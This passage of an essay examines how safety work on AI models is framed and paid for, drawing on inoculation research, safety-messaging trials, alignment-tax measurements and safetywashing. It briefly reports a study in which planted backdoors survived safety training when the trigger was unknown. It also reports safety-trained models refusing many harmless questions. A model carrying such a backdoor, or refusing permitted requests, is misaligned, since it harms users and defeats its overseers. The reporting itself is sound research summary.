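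In 2018 the researchers attributed the pamphlets' success to the information workers received, but they later attributed it to cooperation between managers and workers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because every pamphlet that listed specific risks also appealed to teamwork.

An AI company could copy both parts. If outside testers sent management a long report on a new model, the company could give every engineer on the project a single page naming the main faults, saying that management has agreed to a plan, and explaining how to get help with the repairs. Engineers would then know what their managers had promised, and the managers would be aware of this.

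This could be less effective at AI companies than it was in Chile, for two reasons. The pamphlets worked best where firms had few competitors and workers seldom left, and the leading AI companies don't fit that description well. Chilean workers also had an obvious reason to take part, since the accidents injured them, whereas engineers who repair a model's faults mostly protect other people. The Chilean workers may even have paid for their safety through lower wages, because the 2018 analysis found that wages fell by about 0.8% in firms that received the pamphlets.

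A Belgian trial may soon show whether warnings about cost can reduce accidents. *Nudge theory to reduce workplace accidents in the construction sector* (Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,372 construction firms, most with no more than five full-time workers. Between September and November 2025, some employers received a reminder of their legal duty to provide fall-protection equipment. Others received a warning about the costs of breaking the law, or both messages, as text or as a short video.

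The trial runs until the end of December 2026, and the researchers have not yet published results. They plan to check whether attention to falls leads to more accidents of other kinds. Such an increase would be a useful warning for companies that campaign about one AI risk at a time. The trial doesn't test a message about the benefits of safety, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

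### When warnings provoke resistance

Even if warnings work about as well as promises on average, they can backfire with some people. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the resistance people feel when a message seems to restrict their freedom. An engineer who reads "Skip this test and you will be to blame for a disaster" may look for reasons to think the test is useless.

Loss-framed messages seem most likely to provoke reactance in people who doubt that the precaution works. In one experiment, African American parents read messages about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. Parents with little faith in the vaccine felt more reactance after a loss-framed message than after a gain-framed one, and this affected whether they intended to vaccinate their child. The framing made little difference among parents who trusted the vaccine.

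A warning about skipped tests may therefore annoy engineers who think the tests catch nothing, and they are the ones who most need persuading. According to the theory behind OSHA's fear brochure, fear changes behaviour when readers feel able to avoid the harm, so a warning should explain how the precaution helps. A team lead could write, "Last year these tests caught two faults that would have exposed customer data", if that is true.

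Reactance may be small on average. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* reports an experiment in which 1,350 people read about organ donation. Loss-framed messages made readers angrier than gain-framed ones did, but only by about 0.15 standard deviations. More forceful language produced a similarly small increase in people's sense that their freedom was under threat, and it barely affected their anger. A writer who wants to avoid both reactions should therefore consider a message's tone as well as its framing.

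Telling people to change how they work can also provoke reactance. Niesta Kayser, Graupmann and colleagues (2016), in *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, let participants solve problems with any strategy, then told them to switch. Participants resisted more and performed worse when the request was about avoiding something bad than when it was about achieving something good. A new release procedure puts engineers in a similar position, because it takes away a method they chose themselves. Researchers have also tried to reduce reactance by warning people that they may feel it, as in *Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication*.

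The coal miner surveys give some evidence that positive messages can make workers feel less manipulated. In the second survey, miners who had received positive postcards felt less manipulated than any other group. Miners who had received no postcards felt the most manipulated, so the negative postcards don't seem to have caused the feeling. Before the campaign began, many miners may already have resented being told to protect their hearing, and the positive postcards may have reduced that resentment.

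Managers may find it hard to predict how their staff will respond to safety messages. The OECD's *Findings from experiments on fostering a culture of safety* describes a survey in which staff at regulators and energy companies in four countries rated several ways of encouraging safe behaviour. Senior managers liked them more than other staff did, and people closer to the front line thought less of their organisation's safety culture. These were opinions about imagined situations, but they suggest that an executive's enthusiasm for a safety campaign is a poor guide to how engineers will receive it. A company can find out cheaply by first showing draft messages to a few dozen engineers, as Stephenson and colleagues did with their 36 miners.

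## Whether a safety argument survives pressure to ship

A team may agree with a memo that lists only the benefits of safety tests, then change its mind when somebody points out that a rival is about to ship. Experiments on persuasion suggest that one-sided arguments give little protection against later attacks. People hold on to a belief better if they have already read some opposing arguments and rebuttals, a technique called inoculation. The effect is moderate, fades within weeks, and is better established for beliefs than for behaviour. There don't seem to be any published trials of inoculating professionals against pressure to cut corners, so the technique's value to a release team is uncertain.

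### How inoculation is meant to work

An inoculation message exposes readers to weakened arguments against something they already believe. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a stronger one.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) describes the two main parts of an inoculation message. A forewarning tells readers that other people will challenge their position, which should make them feel threatened enough to prepare a defence. The message then raises a few likely challenges and rebuts them. For example, a message for teenagers might warn them that friends will press them to smoke, mention the claim that smoking isn't harmful, and explain why it is false.

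Suppose the team from the release memo has agreed to two more weeks of tests. Its safety lead could try to protect that agreement with a message like this one, in which the facts are again invented:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| **Upside presentation** | "Two more weeks of safety tests will secure $18 million of the $20 million this release should earn." |
| **Forewarning** | "As the launch gets closer, people will press you to skip the tests, and some of their arguments may tempt you to change your mind." |
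| **Counter-argument** | "You may hear that the tests never find anything." |
| **Rebuttal** | "They found serious faults in two of our last 20 models." |
| **Counter-argument** | "You may hear that the risk is speculative." |
| **Rebuttal** | "One of those faults would have shown customers each other's medical records." |
| **Counter-argument** | "You may hear that a rival will ship first." |
| **Reply** | "That could happen. The $2 million we expect to lose already includes customers who would go to a rival." |

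The safety lead doesn't have to predict every objection. Banas and Rains pooled the inoculation experiments in 2010 and found that people also resisted arguments the message had not mentioned, an effect researchers call umbrella protection.

The message can be cheerful or stern. *Inoculation theory revisited* (2025) describes two experiments by Pfau and colleagues on the emotional tone of inoculation messages. In 2001, a message designed to make readers happy produced more resistance than one designed to make them angry. In 2009, happy, angry and purely rational messages all worked, although readers of the happy message felt less threatened and less involved. A team lead who presents safety as a benefit can therefore keep the positive tone, as long as the message also includes the counter-arguments.

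### The original experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) studied beliefs that people seldom hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Students at the University of Illinois read counter-arguments with rebuttals for some of these beliefs, and only supporting arguments or nothing at all for others. A few days later they read a strong attack on each belief and changed their minds least about the beliefs for which they had read rebuttals.

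The 1961 paper contained too few statistics to calculate the exact size of the effect. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. The students read their essays, rated each belief from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true), and read the attacks two to seven days later.

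| What students read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counter-arguments with rebuttals** | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| **Supporting arguments only** | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| **Nothing** | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Presenting only the upside of safety work resembles the essays that contained only supporting arguments. Students who read those essays were the most convinced at first, but after the attack they were hardly more convinced than students who had read nothing. A team lead who compared the two kinds of message by polling engineers the same afternoon would probably find the upbeat one more convincing and choose it, even though it protects less against later attacks.

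Inoculation reduced the loss of belief but didn't prevent it, and it worked better for the belief about education than for the one about antibiotics. On education, belief fell by 1.7 points among inoculated students and by 3.0 among students who had read nothing. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.1 and 1.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Fransen and colleagues reused the original antibiotics essays, and they suggest that the 60-year-old arguments may no longer have seemed credible. Engineers might likewise dismiss a rebuttal based on faults in a model that the company retired two years ago.

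The experiment also excluded anyone who rated either belief below 10, so it is evidence about how to keep existing supporters. A release team will usually include some people who never thought the tests were worthwhile, and they may agree with the counter-arguments.

In Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, inoculation raised resistance by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no message, much the same as in the replication. Compared with purely supportive messages, it raised resistance by only about 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the replication found about 0.5, and only about half of the studies made this comparison. Resistance was as strong after several days as immediately after the message, but it declined after two weeks.

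The meta-analysis also found that messages that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance. This is a problem for the theory, because feeling threatened is supposed to motivate people to defend their beliefs. If threat matters little, the safety lead can keep the forewarning to a sentence and put the effort into good rebuttals.

### Reminders before the decision

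A team may agree to safety tests months before anyone has a reason to drop them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly inoculation wears off and whether a reminder helps. In one experiment, 1,825 people were due to see a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Some first read an inoculation message that warned them about such claims and rebutted them.

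| When people saw the petition | Advantage over people who had not read the message |
|---|---|
| **Immediately** | 0.74 standard deviations |
| **After 8 days** | 0.38 |
| **After 29 days** | 0.28 |
| **After 29 days, with a second reading at about 8 days** | 0.48 |

The second reading seems to have helped, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). The second reading clearly improved people's memory of the message but did not increase their motivation to resist misinformation. Across the five experiments, how much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted.

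The effect of Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves, wore off faster. It was large at first but no longer significant after nine days. This is a reason for a release team to use a short written message, which the safety lead sends again a day or two before the release meeting. The reminder may help only a little, but it takes almost no effort.

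### Better judgement or general distrust

Most recent inoculation research is about false news. Fransen and colleagues point out that much of it differs from McGuire's method because it teaches people to recognize manipulative techniques rather than strengthening a particular belief. But researchers in this field disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling good information from bad or only more suspicious of everything, and that question matters for release teams too.

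Suppose engineers hear ten sound and ten unsound arguments for skipping various tests. Two training courses both teach them to reject more of the unsound ones:

| | Unsound arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.1 |
| **After course A** | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.7 |
| **After course B** | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.1 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators who had to tell aircraft from static:

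> d′ = z(share of unsound arguments rejected) − z(share of sound arguments rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between sound and unsound arguments. Course A improves the engineers' judgement, while course B only makes them harder to persuade. A researcher who counted only the unsound arguments the engineers rejected would conclude that the courses work equally well.

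Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that researchers had made this mistake. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game and found that, when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games worked like course B, leading players to rate more of both the false and the true news as false.

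Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical of news in general.

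The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this analysis impressive but notes that all the data came from the supporters' own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study in which inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true news from false.

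A later experiment by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), *Re-examining the bad news game*, did not settle the matter. The 150 Indian adults who rated headlines before and after playing Bad News showed no significant change in discrimination or general scepticism, though a sample of that size could miss a very small effect. Two of the three researchers had written the original criticism, so neither side's results are fully independent of its earlier position.

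Seabrooke and colleagues think people may learn more from judging examples and finding out whether they were right. The evidence for this is weak so far. In one experiment that added feedback exercises to the game, discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations. An AI company could still try this with its own records by showing engineers the reasons colleagues gave for skipping a test and asking them to guess which releases later went wrong.

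### Holding a position against a manager

An engineer may remember and believe every rebuttal and still drop the tests because her manager wants to ship and decides whether she gets promoted. Inoculation could help her answer the manager's arguments, but it doesn't change the manager's power over her career.

Teenagers face a similar kind of social pressure to smoke. Compton and colleagues report that an inoculation programme in American schools helped only pupils with low self-esteem to resist smoking in its first year. In a follow-up as much as 84 weeks after the pupils had watched the inoculation videos, weak effects on their attitudes remained, but the programme had no lasting effect on their intentions to avoid smoking.

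In another school experiment, a message about what other pupils thought of drinking protected attitudes better than one that gave information about alcohol. Pupils who read the message about peers believed that fewer of their peers approved of drinking. Engineers may also overestimate how many of their colleagues want to ship. If a survey shows that most of the team would support a delay, the safety lead could add that result to the safety message.

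Inoculation has also failed to protect people's commitments. In *Inoculating Resolve*, researchers asked 137 American students about their New Year resolutions in early 2020. Some read a 214-word message that warned them about challenges to their resolutions and explained how to overcome them. Among the 99 students who completed the study, the message had no significant effect on attitudes, confidence or intentions a week or more later. Intentions to keep the resolution averaged 81 out of 100 with the message and 82 without it.

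The study was small, and the pandemic disrupted it. The message also had to suit any resolution, from exercise to homework, so it could not include replies to the excuses each student would face. The result is therefore stronger evidence against general encouragement, such as "we will face pressure, but we can overcome it", than against a message with replies to three specific arguments.

Inoculation doesn't clearly change people's intention to share misinformation either. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, found that it improved people's ability to tell credible from false information by 0.20 standard deviations. The average reduction in their intention to share misinformation was larger, at 0.35, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a slight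 increase.

There is even less data on real behaviour. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that few field studies exist and that none measured behaviour such as sharing. One experiment on a simulated social network, however, found that inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation. The statement also notes that people have to choose to take part. At a company, the engineers who most dislike the safety team may be the least likely to read its messages.

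The safety lead could warn those engineers that they may resent being told to run more tests, in the hope of reducing that resentment. In one study of 275 students, such warnings, called inoculation messages, reduced reactance (resistance to being told what to do) to advice about binge drinking. But *Testing Psychological Inoculation to Reduce Reactance to Vaccine-Related Communication*, which had 710 participants, found that a warning did not reduce reactance to a message promoting a fictitious vaccine and was counterproductive in some cases. Because the results are mixed, the safety lead should probably leave the warning out.

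A plan of action may help more than another argument. Compton and colleagues compare inoculation with if–then plans, in which people decide in advance how to respond to a particular situation. They cite a large body of research in which such plans helped people keep up healthy behaviour. An engineer's plan might be "If someone asks me to skip a test, I will ask for the request in writing." She could follow it even if she couldn't win the argument, but we can't tell from research on diet and exercise whether she would do so in front of an impatient manager.

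Researchers have begun to apply inoculation to AI, but for people who use AI systems rather than ML practitioners. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching users how these systems fail by letting them experience some failures first. An experiment with ML practitioners would need to put them under pressure from somebody else. For example, engineers could agree to run a paid safety check and then read either an upside message or an inoculation message. A week later, an actor playing a product manager would argue for skipping the check, and the researchers would count how many engineers still ran it.

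### When the counter-argument is true

Arguments for shipping may be true, whereas inoculations against false news rebut claims that their designers know are false. Safety work has costs, and in the release example, a manager could correctly say that skipping the tests earns the same $18 million on average as running them.

If the safety lead presented this argument as a feeble excuse, the engineers would be less able to recognize a good reason. That would be manipulation, even if the tests were worthwhile. The engineers rely on the safety lead to describe the other side fairly, and they may never find out if the lead doesn't. Umbrella protection could make the harm worse by leading them to resist other true arguments, such as that another team has already run the same tests.

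Some techniques that strengthen inoculation would be especially hard to justify among colleagues. *Inoculation theory revisited* describes an experiment in which Miller and colleagues added to the forewarning a claim that opponents threatened readers' freedom to think for themselves. These readers resisted the later attack more than people given an ordinary inoculation. But a product manager who wants to meet a deadline is not usually threatening anyone's freedom of thought, and engineers who believed she was would find it harder to work with her.

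An honest message concedes a true point and explains what that point leaves out. The safety lead could write, "Shipping now would earn just as much on average, but that figure doesn't count the harm to users if a fault gets through." The example message also concedes that a rival may ship first and explains that the estimate already allows for this. If the rival then announces a much earlier date than anyone expected, the estimate is outdated and the team should reconsider.

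Some evidence suggests that inoculation can leave people's judgement of true arguments intact. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants judged true and false statements for and against delaying climate action. An inoculation about accuracy made them slightly better (about 0.1 standard deviations) at judging false arguments for delay and had practically no effect on how they judged true ones. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers were trying to counter disinformation, whereas a safety lead who wants the tests to go ahead has more reason to blur the difference between true and false arguments.

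One safeguard is to let the product manager write the counter-arguments and to print them unchanged beside the replies. This would weaken the protection somewhat, because McGuire thought the opposing arguments had to be too weak to persuade anyone. The manager's case might convince a few engineers that the tests aren't worth a two-week delay. If their reasons are good, the company is better off hearing them before it commits to the delay.

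## What safety work costs and returns in AI development

Safety leads can honestly present a safety measure as a benefit only if it is one, and measures differ a lot in how beneficial they are. Training a language model to follow instructions usually makes it more useful. In a 2025 experiment, training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests halved its test scores, although newer methods avoid most of that loss. Nobody seems to have published measurements of what it costs a company to delay or withhold a model, the two measures companies have the least commercial reason to take.

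### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

The idea of an alignment tax is older than today's chatbots. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists a 2017 article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, perhaps by agreeing that everyone will accept it, or researchers can reduce it. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discussed reducing the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

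Presenting safety work as a benefit can only affect a team's willingness to do it. It may persuade a team to spend two weeks on tests, but the tests still take two weeks. A faster test suite would reduce that time however the work was presented.

Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

| Tax | What the developer gives up | Example |
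|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | The aligned model does worse at some tasks | InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, lost ground on question answering and translation |
| **Development** | Researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who rate answers | InstructGPT cost perhaps 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from |
| **Time-to-deployment** | Weeks or months before release | Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models |

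The $2 million in the release memo is a time-to-deployment tax, because customers who would have paid for the model have to wait. A development tax is easier to budget for, since most of it doesn't depend on the model's size.

Leike suggests converting a performance tax into computing power. If an aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match the unaligned one, it uses twice as much computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (The essay says 40%, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

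Leike thought that even a 10% loss in performance from safety work could drive away many customers, because they can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety limits that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits and became more popular, though they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

A high performance tax matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

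### How the price changes with capability

The safety tax may rise or fall as models improve. A safety tax function gives the safety spending a technology needs at each level of capability, as a share of capability spending. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials in buildings, while others, such as computer security, need more work with every advance.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on one model's capabilities and $1 billion on the next. If each model needs $10 million of safety work, the safety tax falls from 10% of capabilities spending to 1%. If the second model needs $300 million of safety work, the tax rises to 30%. In that case, a memo describing safety work as cheap would be correct for the first model but badly wrong for the second.

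Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to measure how the price changes. The framework treats the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as a power of the model's size N:

> effort = a × N^α

Effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1. The table converts Canale's estimates into the extra computing power needed for a model ten times as large.

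| Problem | Estimate of α | Effort for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| **False answers** | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| **Risky attitudes that a model states about itself** | 0.48 | 3 times |
| **Attacks on text classifiers** | 0.60 | 4 times |
| **Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please)** | 0.89 | 8 times |

A company whose safety budget grew as fast as its models could afford the effort needed for all four problems. But the sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to rule out effort growing faster than that, and effort on false answers and risky attitudes rose more steeply among the larger models. Canale also shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, measurements on small models underestimate how fast effort will grow. Most of the experiments used one family of open models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is a common measure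 of a model's size), and Canale makes no claim about the leading companies' models.

The amount of work needed also depends on whether developers know what to look for. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but when the trigger was unknown, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

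### Early results from human feedback

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that training GPT-3 with human feedback reduced its performance on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French to English. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material made the declines smaller on every test. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation.

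Training InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing power, only about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.) People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues called this good news, because developers might not adopt an alignment technique with a high "tax".

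In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of several sizes. The small models performed worse on tests after the training, losses the researchers called severe "alignment taxes". Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests that gave them no worked examples, and as well as before on tests that gave them some. Similar training also made code-specialized models better at programming.

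These models are small and old by today's standards, and much of their training aimed at helpfulness. According to Bai and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues didn't train InstructGPT for harmlessness at all. Bai and colleagues trained for both and found that the two goals conflicted. A model that had learned to recognize helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognizing harmless ones, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. The results therefore support presenting training as a benefit when it makes a model more helpful, but they are weaker evidence for doing so when it teaches a model to refuse.

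### What safety training costs reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how refusal training affects a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, used long reasoning written by another AI model.

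They tested the results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

| Model | Average test score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original, before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **s1.1-32B, after reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **s1.1-32B with SafeChain** | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| **s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal** | 32.5% | 0.8% |

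Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. This large performance tax came with a very small development tax, since the safety training took only about ten minutes on eight powerful chips.

The size of the tax depends on which model is the baseline. The SafeChain model was 7 points less accurate than s1.1-32B and gave half as many harmful answers. It was 16 points more accurate than the original model, which had no reasoning training, but gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. A product team could therefore describe the safety training as a tax on reasoning, and a safety team could describe it as repairing some of the damage from reasoning training.

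*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety team some support. The study compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, with everything else unchanged. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, including from 31.7% to 40.8% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The increase was only 1.7 percentage points in the largest model, which had 8 billion.

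Safety training can also lower a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell from 49% to 41% and its share of harmful answers didn't fall.

Much of the loss in reasoning ability seems to come from training a model on another model's words. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples lowered it only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones.

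The method helped much less with another set of safety examples, STAR-1, where the score was 40.7% without rewriting and 44.1% with it. Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, so developers may be using far more safety examples than they need.

Other researchers change the training itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, calculate at each step which change to the model would improve its safety and which would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that harms reasoning. Let s be the safety change and r the reasoning change, each a list of adjustments to the model's parameters. When s · r is negative, the method replaces s with

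> s − (s · r / r · r) × r

Suppose safety would improve if one parameter fell by 3 and another rose by 4, while reasoning would improve if the first parameter rose by 1. Then s is (−3, 4), r is (1, 0), and the corrected change is (0, 4), which leaves the first parameter unchanged. The model still becomes safer, but more slowly than it would with s.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. A model twice as large improved slightly on the same general tests. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the averages don't show some losses, such as the smaller model's drop from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test.

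After safety training, the smaller model also refused 47.7% of the harmless questions in three tests, up from 4.7%. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22.3%. The researchers chose questions that could look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a nurse asking about lethal doses might see many. A memo that included only the mathematics and coding scores would leave out this part of the tax.

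Safety methods that need less training are also appearing. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports strong safety results from 1,000 training examples without reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues used only 30 training prompts to make a small reasoning model safer while largely preserving its mathematics score.

Reviews of the field have become somewhat more hopeful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods reduced the tax but still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other. This is sensible advice for release teams too, because the tax in these experiments ranged from nothing to more than two-thirds of a model's test score.

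### The case for a negative tax

LessWrong's *alignment tax* calls a tax of zero the best case, because developers would then have no reason to release an unaligned system. A 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, questions whether zero is the best case, since aligning a system could also make it better. If it did, even a company that cared only about profit would want to align its models.

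Definitions of the safety tax differ on whether it can be negative. Sun and colleagues count any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so an improvement from 70 to 75 is a tax of −5.

There is good evidence that training models to follow instructions has a negative tax. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size, because ordinary models aren't trained to help. Making models more reliable probably has a negative tax too. A hospital that buys a model to summarize patients' records wants it to invent fewer facts, and so does anyone worried about the patients. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text.

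But a model that follows instructions will also follow bad ones. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked InstructGPT for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Bai and colleagues found it far easier to get harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful.

The negative tax also has limits as an argument for safety work. If a measure's benefits exceed its costs, a company should adopt it anyway, so the argument is strongest where it is least needed. It doesn't help with measures that have a net cost, such as delaying a release or withholding a model.

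This objection goes slightly too far, because companies overlook profitable opportunities. In the OSHA trial, a brochure nearly doubled requests for free safety visits, which many employers may not have known about. Also, if one team pays for tests and another handles complaints after release, the first may skip tests that would save the company money. Presenting safety work as a benefit can help correct such mistakes.

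Presenting safety work as a benefit can't make up for the benefit going to somebody else. Suppose the tests in the release memo cost $2.5 million rather than $2 million. The company then earns $17.5 million if it runs them and $18 million on average if it doesn't. Suppose also that a serious fault would cost users $10 million that the company never has to repay. Since the chance of a fault is one in ten, the tests save users $1 million on average.

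The tests are worth running for everyone combined, but the company loses $500,000 on average. Its safety lead could truthfully write that the tests "secure $17.5 million of $20 million", but it would be false to write that they pay for themselves, and the finance department could easily check. An honest memo would include both the company's average loss and the $1 million that the tests save its users.

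Companies under heavy competition may reject a safety measure even when it would help others much more than it would hurt the company. Leike argues that these companies can't take on significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. For such measures, a rule that also binds competitors may therefore achieve more than a more persuasive memo.

### Safetywashing

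Even a measured improvement in safety can be misleading. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word "safetywashing" for passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, they examined whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measured anything that capability benchmarks did not.

They first collected the scores of dozens of models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This one score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Finally, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

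> correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, if five models rank in the same order on capability and safety, except that the last two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is then 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict the safety ranking almost perfectly.

Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so these two alignment benchmarks were about as closely related to capability as another capability benchmark would be.

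If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, its users are safer. But they would probably have got that improvement from the next model anyway, so a company shouldn't count it as a return on its safety budget.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that scored models at random would have no correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while tests labelled with the same safety concept did not. A company could therefore pick whichever safety test made its model look best.

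Safety scores on newer tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, follow capability less closely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that, among models from the same organization, correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero. After adjusting for capability, which organization made a model accounted for about a third of the variation in one safety measure and more than half in another. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter, although the study covered few models, and half the models in one test refused every harmful request.

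Other reviews also separate safety from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training agents specifically for safety reduced their weaknesses more than greater capability alone would predict. Greater capability can even make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is much better than GPT-2 at most tasks but may be less safe, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

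### When a company rewards only the upside

A company that judges safety work by its commercial benefits may fund capability research and call it safety work. Suppose a safety team has the budget for only one of two projects. One would collect more human ratings, which would raise the model's Chatbot Arena score and please customers. The other would search for backdoors. Customers would never notice a search that found nothing, and finding a backdoor would delay the release.

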